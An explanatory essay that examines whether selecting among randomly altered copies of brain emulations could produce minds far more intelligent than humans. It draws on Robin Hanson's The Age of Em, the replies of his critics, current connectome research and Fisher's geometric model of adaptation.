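# Could Selection Make Brain Emulations Much More Intelligent?

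## What brain emulations are and what selecting among them would involve

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, and the people working towards it expect to need decades. The idea has still attracted study because the owner of a working emulation could copy a skilled mind as easily as a file. In the fullest treatment, *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecasts an economy in which emulations ("ems") do nearly all the work. Hanson expects that people will still understand brains poorly at that point, and so will improve emulated minds only by "a limited set of tweaks", small useful adjustments that leave the mind's organisation unchanged. Critics answer that people could improve emulations without understanding how brains work. They argue that someone could copy an emulation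 many times, alter the copies at random, test them and begin again from the best. Repeating this process might produce minds far more intelligent than any person's.

### How an emulation would work

Building an emulation takes a detailed scan of a brain, working models of each of its cell types, and enough computing power to run the emulation. According to the online discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* divides the task similarly, into scanning, translation and simulation.

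Scanning at the necessary resolution destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes photograph each section, software traces every nerve fibre from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons (nerve cells) connect to which others and through how many synapses (contact points). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), estimates that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

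A connectome shows the route of every connection between neurons, but not how strong each connection is or how it changes when the animal learns, as *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей* (2026) points out in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Models of the cells have to supply the rest. The simplest models track a neuron's electrical charge, which builds up with input, gradually leaks away, and resets when it reaches a set level and the cell fires. The most detailed follow the separate channels through which ions cross the cell's membrane. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues say it might need to include hormones, signalling molecules and the non-neuronal cells called glia, among other things. The physicist Richard Jones, whom the discussion guide cites, thinks that it would have to model individual molecules and that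 the project is therefore infeasible.

Emulating a mouse brain would take around 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory, according to the survey. A single current AI chip is fast enough but has too little memory, since the largest hold 288 gigabytes. Multiplying the survey's memory figure per neuron by the 86 billion neurons of a human brain gives 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for each running copy, or the memory of some 4,500 to 9,000 of those chips. Hardware will improve before anyone needs it for this purpose, but any plan to test huge numbers of emulations would still have to pay for the computing resources each one uses.

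None of these steps requires knowing how thought arises. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared emulation to porting software, or moving a program to a new language or machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding it. In a brain, the counterpart of a line of code is a small unit such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, which has a limited number of internal states and ways of affecting its neighbours. If the model of each unit is good enough, the assembled whole should respond to the world as the original did. Hanson expects good enough models to exist because ordinary physics is finite and local, and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. That stability also matters for altering an emulation without breaking it.

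Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. Selection by altering brains requires emulation in this sense, because the brain's working parts can be changed only in a model that has them.

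### Where the research stands

The largest brains that anyone has mapped completely belong to fruit flies. In September 2026 an international consortium published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. Reconstructing them took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that the team cut the poppy-seed-sized nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year to image them, and that the finished map contains 124 million synaptic connections. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly.

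Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish in enough detail to show single synapses and are now correcting the tracing, and the fly team also aims to map the adult *Danionella*, a small relative of the zebrafish, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The largest dense reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues found in mice covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain. The largest human reconstruction also covers about a cubic millimetre and contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which proofreaders had fully checked 104.

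Recordings of living brains lag behind the maps. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The nearest attempts reach about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have also rarely mapped and recorded the same individual, so modellers have to guess how the mapped cells behave.

A much-publicised demonstration in March 2026 showed how much guessing brain emulation still involves. The San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a virtual insect that walks, grooms itself and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. When the body touches virtual sugar, taste neurons switch on, activity spreads through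 the network, and a motor neuron triggers feeding. But every neuron in the model has the same threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these cell by cell, as Троицкий вариант — Наука notes. Learning and hormones are largely missing. A handful of output neurons steer walking controllers that engineers trained separately, and the engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand.

Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues posted a paper on an experiment they had begun the previous December. They had connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a model of the wrong animal's brain can make the body walk, walking is poor evidence that a brain model is right. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded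 that the company had not made a full copy of a fly. Eon's demonstration also falls well short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation, which requires, among other things, connections that grow and disappear with experience and several interacting systems of chemical signals.

The forecasts are more hopeful than this record might suggest. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a digest of the same survey, says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and cost a few hundred million dollars at most. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the cost of proofreading a complete mouse connectome at $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that the whole map could be made for $100 million in about five years, thanks to tissue that swells for easier imaging, coloured protein labels for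 each neuron and better tracing software. It calls a human emulation "likely in the next few decades". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date, but the two forecasts are not independent, because an Allen researcher helped to write the survey.

### Emulation and other AI

Hanson's scenario depends on emulations arriving while other kinds of AI are still weak. Extrapolating from AI's rate of progress, Hanson supposed that it would be "less than halfway to human level" when the first emulations appeared, leaving a substantial period of high demand for emulated workers. By late 2026 the order looks reversed. AI systems that aren't based on brain scans match or surpass skilled people in much of mathematics and programming, though they have real gaps elsewhere, and nobody has emulated even a fly. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the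 AI transition* is about whether emulation could come soon enough to reduce the risks of developing superintelligent AI.

This mainly weakens Hanson's forecast of the labour market, but it also bears on whether selection could make emulations smarter. Tweaks are limited because people understand brains poorly, and if powerful AI already exists when the first emulation runs, people may soon understand them much better.

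### Copies, speed and spurs

A copy of an emulation begins with exactly the memories, habits and skills of its source and diverges from then on. Hanson calculates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes (minutes as the emulation experiences them). If an alteration went wrong, the owner could return to the last saved state and lose little.

Emulations could also run at different speeds. A "kilo-em" thinks a thousand times faster than a human and experiences a year in under nine hours. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. An hour of one kilo-em would then cost about the same as an hour of a thousand copies at human speed, and speeding up a test would finish it sooner without making it cheaper.

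In Hanson's forecast, most work is done by spurs, which are copies made for a short task, often an hour long, that then end or retire. Hanson introduced them for economic reasons, but they could also serve as test subjects. An experimenter could alter a spur, test it for an hour, and keep only the score, plus the alteration if the score was good. At a kilo-em's speed, the test would take 3.6 seconds of real time.

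### Three ways of selecting

Selection in biology works on differences between individuals (variation) that parents pass to their offspring (inheritance) and that affect which individuals reproduce. For example, if a farmer breeds only from the sheep with the thickest wool, after enough generations the average fleece may be thicker than the thickest one was at the start, even if the farmer knows nothing about how sheep grow wool.

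Variation among emulations can come from random changes, made without knowing whether they will help, such as small shifts in the strengths of connections. It can also come from chosen changes, which someone with some knowledge of brains expects to help. A copied emulation inherits every alteration and every memory, whereas a lamb inherits a shuffled half of each parent's genes and nothing its parents learned. In each round of selection, the owner alters copies, tests them and makes the next copies from the best.

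A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, writing about evolving AI from scratch, noted that such a search has two advantages over natural evolution: it can discard most of its candidates, and it can tie reproduction directly to a score on an intelligence test. Another commenter asked what set of problems would select for general intelligence and not some specialised trick. Selecting among emulations raises the same difficulty, although a search that starts from a human mind at least starts from general intelligence.

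Discussion of selecting emulations tends to run together three processes that have very different limits.

One form of selection is choosing whom to scan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the copies of about a thousand people, who are roughly as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. This selection is powerful, but it can't find anyone better than the best person available.

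*Choosing among copies with different training.* An employer might give a hundred copies of one lawyer a hundred different educations, then make many more copies of the most successful one. Hanson therefore expects employers to want trainees to vary widely but workers to vary little. This method can find the best use of a brain, but it cannot take that brain beyond what it can learn. Hanson also thinks that within a few subjective centuries, minds grow too inflexible to compete.

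*Altering brains and keeping the best* can produce gains that accumulate, because each round starts from the winner of the last, and the results aren't limited to what any living person can do. This is the only process in dispute. Hanson bases the forecast on the other two and also allows for perhaps a thousand useful tweaks, but not for a long series of cumulative improvements.

### What "substantially more intelligent" could mean

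People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the term general intelligence, or *g*, for what performance on many different tests has in common, and usually express it as IQ, a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160. IQ ranks people against one another. The top-ranked person among eight billion would score about 195 on this curve, and there is nobody to rank beyond that. A forecast of emulations with an IQ of 300 would therefore mean little unless the forecaster also described what such a mind could do.

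Comparing typical emulations with three levels of ability avoids some of this trouble. The lowest is the level of the best living people. The next is somewhat higher, above every living person by a margin like the one between the best minds in a field and its good professionals. The highest is what Bostrom calls superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

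Copying alone meets the lowest standard for "much more intelligent". If someone scans a few outstanding people and runs a million copies of each, the typical emulation is outstanding even though nobody has altered its brain. A prediction that emulations will be brilliant on average is therefore no evidence that altering brains works. Speed doesn't settle whether an emulation is more intelligent either. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times as fast as a human, can finish a year's work within a day, but its original could have reached the same result in a year.

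## The dispute over The Age of Em

Hanson and his critics agree that copying could fill an economy with outstanding minds. They disagree about whether anyone could make those minds better than the human originals without first understanding how the minds work. Hanson took a position on this question 22 years before *The Age of Em*, in an essay that also contains much of the critics' case.

### Values that evolve, minds that stay the same

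In that essay, *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson expected the values of emulated people to evolve quickly but their mental abilities to stay much the same. Values would evolve because new copies cost money, and investors would lend it to the people most likely to repay it: capable workers who accepted very low wages and didn't much mind if a particular copy soon came to an end. Copies of a few such people would fill the economy. After that, Hanson wrote, values could change only as fast as they drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. The same would go for intelligence. Selection can quickly favor the most intelligent people available for scanning, but further gains require new variation.

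Hanson saw no such supply for mental abilities. He expected that people who understood the brain poorly would not modify it much. Evolution had also left the brain's older systems mostly alone, adding new functions by wrapping new modules around them.

Yet the essay also describes something close to the procedure that critics later proposed. Hanson suggested that investors might speed up the evolution of values by changing minds crudely, with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and rerunning each experiment from an identical starting point. He didn't recommend this, but he thought that someone would do it if it worked. He suspected that it would be unnecessary, because people's values already vary enough to meet the demand. That argument doesn't apply to intelligence, because employers can find people content with low pay to scan, but not a mathematician better than any living person.

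Hanson also defined the "upload era" as ending once people learned enough about the brain's large-scale organisation to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off partial minds. He thought prediction was particularly hard beyond that point. So if selection did work, it would mainly shorten the period that his forecast covers.

### Spaghetti code

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon accepts much of Hanson's picture of the brain but draws a different conclusion. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part causes faults in others, which makes it hard to improve module by module. But Salamon argues that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that people could do the same with emulations, varying both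 their biology and their education. Once they found a version that worked, they could immediately copy it to all their hardware.

Evolution shows that brains can improve without anyone understanding them, but it is less clear whether the owner of an emulation could do the same. Evolution changed the genes that guide a brain's growth, and each altered brain then grew and learned as a whole. Someone who alters an emulation is changing an adult brain whose parts have already adjusted to one another. Evolution also had vast numbers of animals and hundreds of millions of years, while an emulation's owner would have far fewer trials but could test the result of each one much more directly.

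Salamon was mainly interested in safety, and warned that brains could quickly become inhuman once people began to edit them. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examined a different kind of selection, which would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Like Hanson's essay, that paper is about what emulations would come to want, and it leaves open how intelligent they could become.

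### What the book assumes

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson kept his 1994 position but added the tweaks. When he summarizes the book's assumptions, he calls the tweaks limited but doesn't give a number.

Hanson uses the figure of a thousand tweaks in a separate argument about wages. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation by the time employers can choose among a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful tweaks. The figure marks a stage in the growth of competition, and he doesn't present it there as a limit on how much a mind can improve. A thousand small gains might still add up to a large one. If each tweak raised a worker's output by 0.1% and the gains compounded, output would multiply by about 2.7. If the tweaks interfered with one another, or all relieved the same bottleneck, the total gain might be tiny. An employer could find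 out only by trying combinations on copies, and could then keep the best, so Hanson's scenario leaves room for some selection among altered brains.

Critics usually report that Hanson makes two claims against going further. The first is that brains are fragile, so random changes will damage them. The second is that people know too little about brains to choose changes that help. The second claim fits Hanson's assumption that brains will still be poorly understood, but the first is harder to match to the book. The Age of Em has a section on "Fragility", but Hanson's summary of that chapter concerns ageing, the loss of flexibility that eventually forces emulations to retire. A mind could become inflexible in this way without being easy to break. Hanson's 1994 argument that emulation was possible also relied on brain states being stable against small disturbances.

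Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage from the book that comes closer to the critics' version. In it Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt a "local" intelligence explosion, in which a small team's AI improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world economy within days or months. One is that brains resemble ecosystems, cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". If a mind's ability is spread over many small parts that each work well, no single insight will improve it much. The mailing-list exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em* contains the similar point that nobody knows that the brain is more modular than ordinary software, or that it embodies only a few principles.

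This is a good argument against a sudden redesign, but a weaker one against selection, which would work on the details, keeping one small improvement and then looking for the next. If each detail contributes very little, testers might struggle to tell a real gain from luck, and progress would be slow. Hanson's comparison with cities and ecosystems doesn't settle whether the steps would be that small, since both improve largely through piecemeal trial and error. Several of the other fifteen reasons concern one team outrunning everyone else, so they don't apply if every large firm can run the same search and emulations everywhere become more intelligent together.

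### Random changes and the replies to them

After the book appeared, critics in online discussions proposed a way around the limit on tweaks. They would run an evolutionary algorithm on emulated brains, with many automated rounds of selection that score the copies on something like general intelligence. Blind selection would only have to produce unusually good brain researchers, the critics suggest, because these altered minds could then work out how to improve themselves deliberately, and each improvement would make the next easier to find.

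Both sides expect the average random change to do harm, and the critics accept that their procedure would create large numbers of psychologically broken copies. Selection could still succeed if a few changes helped and the tests could identify them. If one alteration in 10,000 brought a detectable improvement, a batch of 50,000 altered copies would have a more than 99 per cent chance of containing at least one. If only one in a trillion did, the batch would almost certainly contain none. Hanson therefore needs to show that helpful changes are extremely rare, too small to detect, or impossible to combine, not just that a typical change is harmful.

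Some critics reply to the charge of fragility by noting that people can function after losing large parts of the brain, in some cases a whole hemisphere, so brains must tolerate a good deal of alteration. This suggests that more of the altered copies would keep working. But these cases aren't evidence that alteration can improve a brain, because a patient who copes well with a loss hasn't gained anything from it.

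Another critic found it absurd that Hanson imagined trillions of disposable, instantly copyable workers but ignored evolution. In fact, much of the book is about which emulations will win the competition to be copied, and which habits and values will spread as a result. Hanson argues only that in the medium term these pressures will leave emulations similar enough to people for today's social science to apply. A huge population does little to raise intelligence by itself, because unaltered copies have no more potential than the people scanned. Population size matters more once somebody alters the brains in ways that their copies inherit, because a larger population can then include rarer improvements. The same critic thought that the right selection pressures could produce superintelligences in a weekend, but that would depend on how long each test takes. The critic also objected that anyone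 able to emulate a brain must already know a fair amount about how it works.

Hanson's defenders also objected that anyone who could improve emulations with an evolutionary algorithm would probably understand intelligence well enough to build an AI from scratch. This doesn't follow. Farmers can breed woollier sheep without knowing how to build a sheep. Selection needs a working mind to start from, which the emulation supplies, as well as a way to vary it and a test. Building an AI also doesn't require the understanding that the objection assumes. Developers produce today's AI systems by automatically adjusting billions of connection strengths, and they only partly understand the results.

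The objection is stronger as a point about timing. Developers who are good at searching for better artificial minds are likely to succeed with designed minds before anyone can copy a human brain, and by 2026 this had largely happened. Selection among emulations could still work after that, but fewer people would have a reason to try it.

### "At most doubling IQ"

Hanson is also vague about how much the tweaks he allows might achieve. Peter McCluskey (2016), reviewing Hanson's book, reports that it allows tweaks to produce moderate enhancements fairly quickly, "at most doubling IQ", before returns diminish. McCluskey doesn't quote Hanson for this figure, and Hanson gives no number in his own summary of his assumptions, so it is safer to treat the figure as McCluskey's reading.

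The figure has no clear meaning, whoever chose it. Doubling makes sense for a quantity such as length, where zero means none. An IQ of zero is a point about 6.7 standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence, and its position depends on the scale psychologists chose. If they had used a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as some school tests do, an average person would score 500. Doubling that to 1,000 would put them five standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 175. Doubling the same person's score on the usual scale gives an IQ of 200 instead.

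Even so, the concession might be large if read literally. Doubling an average IQ of 100 would give 200. If scores followed a normal curve that far out, only about one person in 76 billion would reach that score, which is fewer than one among everybody now alive. Hanson's emulations would also start above the average, and a scanned scientist with an IQ of 150 would go to 300, well off the end of the scale. If Hanson does allow gains of this size, he already accepts that emulations could surpass every living person, and he and his critics disagree about whether the gains would stop there.

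### Would smarter emulations change the forecast?

Hanson has a second defence, which doesn't depend on the first. Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* records that, in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit, he predicted that emulations would become more intelligent in time but doubted that this would matter much. According to one of the critics who favour evolutionary algorithms, Hanson said in a private conversation that he was not very confident that nobody would use such algorithms to raise emulations' intelligence significantly, but he doubted that the result would change their society dramatically. This account is second-hand, though it fits what Hanson said in public.

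Hanson has also been fairly modest about the forecast as a whole. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes him as expecting his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and to at least 10 per cent regardless. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that he thinks a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one per cent chance.

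The main reason to expect so little difference is economic. Clever people earn more today partly because there are few of them. If employers can make as many copies of a skilled worker as they need, competition pushes the pay of each copy down towards the cost of the hardware. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson therefore expects most of the wage premium for intelligence to disappear. Greater intelligence would affect which minds employers copy, but it would not much raise what a typical copy earns. The dense cities, the cooling pipes and the short-lived spurs also follow from cheap copying and adjustable speed, and would remain if IQ rose.

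The same economics would give firms a strong reason to look for improvements. A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, pointed out that an emulation would need only a small advantage to take over an industry. If an altered version did the same work with 10 per cent less computing, every employer would want it, and its developers might collect 5 per cent of that industry's wages as a licence fee until someone did better. This is a reason to expect heavy spending on the search, but it doesn't show that there are many improvements to find.

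The length of the era is one part of the forecast that depends more directly on how clever emulations are. Hanson expects the era to end after a year or two of calendar time, which is one or two thousand subjective years for emulations running at the typical speed of a thousand times human. His forecast requires the most capable workers in history to spend all that time without understanding brains well enough to redesign them. Alexander thinks this unlikely. Today's brain researchers can't do much to a living brain without risking the patient's life and breaking the law, but researchers in Hanson's world could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any that died. Most governments might forbid such trials, but Hanson himself told his Reddit audience that a few places would let emulations "go wild" and would quickly come to dominate the world economy.

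In two of his fifteen reasons, Hanson argues that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress and that intelligence is not vastly more useful in research than in other work. Even if he is right, researchers who were better at everything would also be better at brain science, so the assumption that brains stay mysterious would become doubtful sooner. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites often support his assertions much less strongly than he implies, and Muehlhauser agreed. Alexander looked up the source for a related claim, that extra research funding brings less than proportionate progress, and found a study of crop productivity and government spending on agricultural research.

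McCluskey finds Hanson's reasons for expecting only small effects "somewhat plausible" but thinks that few sceptics will accept them. He grants that smarter emulations might produce trillions of dollars of benefits without changing the analysis much. He is more concerned about whether higher intelligence would help people handle the risks of superintelligent software. McCluskey writes that Hanson's analysis implies this danger is unlikely but includes no advice on what to do about a modest probability of a huge risk.

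McCluskey also imagines someone tweaking the emulated brain of a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, until it surpasses humans. He thinks this would take only a small change in Hanson's assumptions about how far brains like ours can be tweaked. A possible answer is Hanson's view, included in his list, that human and other primate brains differ only modestly, and that humans pulled ahead mainly by sharing culture, once they had crossed some threshold in their ability to do so. If so, a tweaked bonobo might end up no cleverer than a person raised without other people's knowledge. But Hanson's view also implies that a modest change in a brain can have enormous consequences if it crosses a threshold, and nobody knows whether there are more thresholds above the human level.

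Some readers have objected to Hanson, more generally, that nobody can predict the social behaviour of creatures much smarter than people. This seems too sweeping for his claims about wages and cooling, which rest on competition and physics. It is a stronger objection to his predictions about friendship, love, religion and politics, which he draws from studies of humans.

Alexander worries mainly about motivation. Hanson accepts that competitive emulations might use tweaks to suppress their interest in sex. Alexander replies that drugs can already do this and that employers would go further. They could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain, keeping workers focused without bodily side effects, and they could take control of the brain's reward centres. Alexander expects the resulting workers to be human only in outline, in an economy that has little need for the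 rest of their humanity. None of this would require an emulation to be more intelligent. If Alexander is right, even Hanson's limited set of tweaks would be enough to overturn much of Hanson's picture of emulation society.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Alexander has "too little respect for the functionality" of the human mind. He argues that traits that look wasteful may be useful. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and love and sex help people form and maintain relationships. Hanson thinks it makes more sense to repair and adapt such traits than to throw them out, since they evolved because they helped our ancestors compete.

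This is sensible advice for a designer who wants to delete parts of the mind. Someone who selects among altered copies needs it less, because a copy that has lost something useful should score worse if the test lasts long enough for the loss to show. In Hanson's economy, the test would often be too short. A spur that exists for an hour has no career to plan and little time to benefit from a new friendship, and any opportunity it noticed while daydreaming would be lost unless the spur reported it before ending. An employer who tested altered spurs on an hour's work would tend to select the single-minded workers that Alexander describes, even if the traits they lacked were worth keeping in a longer-lived emulation.

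## What evolutionary theory says about random changes to a complex system

A system can keep working after almost any small change even if almost none of those changes would improve it. If someone randomly nudges all the tuning pins of a slightly flat piano, it will still play, but it will almost certainly sound worse. The dispute over emulations depends on this difference between robustness, the capacity to keep working after a change, and improvability, which is how often and by how much the available changes make a system better. The critics' examples of people who function with half a brain concern robustness, but selection also needs improvability. Evolutionary biologists have studied improvability for nearly a century, because every mutation is a random change to a complex system that already works.

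### Fisher's geometric model

The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published the simplest model of the problem in 1930. Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each independent trait that affects its fitness, or success in reproducing. One point in the space has the best value of every trait, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism in a random direction and increases its fitness if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

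*Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher never specified how often mutations of each size occur. He asked only how likely a mutation of a given size was to help. That suits emulations, where the experimenter would choose the size of the random changes. The dimensions in Fisher's model would be the independent ways of changing the brain that affect its test score.

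Suppose that a brain has n dimensions and is a distance d from the best state, and that someone makes a random change of size r. In a space of many dimensions, a random step goes almost entirely sideways, because there are n − 1 independent ways to go sideways and only one way to go forwards. A purely sideways step ends slightly farther from the target than it began. To make up for that, the step has to carry the brain forwards by more than r²/2d. The forward part of a random step follows a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about r/√n, so the chance that the change helps is about

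1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

With 10,000 dimensions and a distance of 1 to the best state, a random change of size 0.01 has about a 31% chance of helping, and one of size 0.1 has about a 3 in 10 million chance. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) states Fisher's result as a rule of thumb that when n, the number of dimensions, is large, a change has an appreciable chance of helping only if it is smaller than about 1/√n of the distance to the best state, which is 1% in this example.

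The larger change also shows how a system can be both robust and hard to improve. A change of size 0.1 typically leaves the brain at a distance of 1.005, only half a per cent farther from the best state than before. If performance falls gradually with distance, nearly all the altered copies would work about as well as the original. But a million of them would probably include none that worked better.

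### How much one round of selection could achieve

Smaller random changes are more likely to help, with the probability approaching one half as their size approaches zero, but each helpful change brings a smaller gain. The best size is therefore intermediate, and it can be calculated from Fisher's geometric model alone.

Suppose that the experimenter makes N copies, gives each a different random change of size r, and keeps only the best. Let z be the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal curve. For a million copies, z is about 4.86. The winning copy has moved forwards by about zr/√n, and its squared distance from the best state is now about

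d² − 2dzr/√n + r².

This is smallest when r = dz/√n, which makes it d²(1 − z²/n). When z² is small compared with n, the winner is therefore closer to the best state by about

d · z² / 2n.

An experimenter who keeps only the single best copy can't expect to do better than this in one round, since any other size of change gives less. For a million copies per round, the formula gives these results:

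| Dimensions (n) | Share of the remaining distance closed in one round | Rounds needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 12% | about 6 |
| 10,000 | about 0.12% | about 590 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0012% | about 59,000 |
| 86 billion (one for each neuron) | about 0.00000001% | about 5 billion |

Even if the critics' procedure made changes of the best size, fewer than one copy in a hundred would be better than its source, however many dimensions there are.

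The number of copies matters much less than the number of dimensions. Progress in a round depends on z², which rises very slowly with the number of copies. A million copies make only about 2.25 times as much progress as a thousand, and a trillion make about twice as much as a million. In this model, dividing the same number of tests among more rounds is therefore far better than testing more copies in each round, although one of Hanson's critics stressed the trillions of workers in the forecast. With 10,000 dimensions, a single round of a million copies closes about 0.12% of the distance, while a thousand rounds of a thousand copies close about 40%.

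Keeping only the winner also discards most of the information in the test scores. Because an emulation is a file, the experimenter could combine the changes made to all the copies, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the score. The forward parts of these changes would add up, while the sideways parts, which point in every direction, would largely cancel. If the changes are small, performance varies smoothly and every test score is exact, a million copies in 10,000 dimensions would show the right direction precisely enough for one round to close about 90% of the distance. Errors in real test scores would greatly reduce that figure. Still, the formula d·z²/2n is a limit only on keeping the winner, and a better method could exceed it.

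With 10,000 dimensions and a million copies, the winning change moves about 20 times as far sideways as forwards, and the sideways movement cancels half of the gain. *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) describes the same effect in complex organisms, where a beneficial mutation also causes small changes in many other traits. In an emulation, the test might not measure some of the traits that change.

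The geometry doesn't show how intelligent the best state would be. Closing 12% of the distance does not mean a 12% rise in IQ, or in anything else a psychologist could measure. The best brain that random changes could reach might be vastly more capable than any person's, or only slightly more capable than the scanned brain.

### The cost of complexity

Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, calculated how quickly fitness rises as a natural population approaches the best state in Fisher's model. Fisher had already recognized that complex organisms should adapt more slowly than simple ones when their mutations are the same size. Orr found that the slowdown was considerably larger than Fisher's analysis had suggested. The rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions, so an organism with ten times as many dimensions would adapt at most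 a tenth as fast.

According to *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of notes on Orr's paper, Orr built on work by the geneticist Motoo Kimura that connected Fisher's geometry with population genetics. The connection matters because a helpful mutation begins in a single individual, which may die or fail to breed for unrelated reasons. Most helpful mutations are lost this way, especially those with small benefits. The owner of an emulation would avoid that loss, because a copy that scores well can be saved at once. But the gain from keeping the best copy is still proportional to 1/n, so the cost of complexity remains.

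### How many dimensions count

Everything so far depends on n. If n is in the hundreds, blind selection could make large gains in a few rounds, but if it is anywhere near the number of neurons, blind selection of single winners is hopeless. We can't find n just by counting the brain's adjustable parts, because many of them may have no effect on performance, or the same effect as others.

Orr suggested that biologists could define an effective number of dimensions for an adapting species. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, developed the idea and measured this number. They count a trait as a dimension only if it affects fitness and some mutations alter it without altering other traits. Their example is an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. How tightly it binds its raw material and how fast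 it makes the product count as a single dimension if every mutation that changes one also changes the other.

Tenaillon and colleagues estimated this number from the fitness that small populations lose. In a small population, slightly harmful mutations often spread by chance, and the resulting loss of fitness is greater when fitness depends on more traits. They let the virus ΦX174, which infects bacteria, evolve for 450 generations at five population sizes and measured the fitness at which each population settled. The results implied about 45 effective dimensions, although the virus has a genome of some 5,400 letters. Using another group's experiments, they estimated only about 10 for vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects animals and has a genome about twice as long.

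Nobody has made a similar estimate for the human brain. But the virus estimates show that effective dimension can be a hundred or a thousand times smaller than the number of parts, and that it needn't grow with that number. Researchers have also measured something similar in artificial neural networks, which are a closer comparison to the brain.

Effective dimension also depends on the surroundings. Tenaillon and colleagues point out that being able to digest two sugars rather than one makes a microbe more complex only if both sugars might be present. For an emulation, the test takes the place of the surroundings. A narrow test, such as one on mental arithmetic, might involve few dimensions and allow rapid progress, but only in that skill. A test broad enough to reward general intelligence would probably involve more dimensions, so gains would come more slowly.

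Biologists have also questioned Fisher's assumption that each mutation affects every trait. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, calls Fisher's model a "toy model" and reports that most genes appear to affect only a few traits, while a small number affect many. Zhang adds that studies may undercount the traits a gene affects, because nobody can measure all of an organism's traits and many effects are too small to detect.

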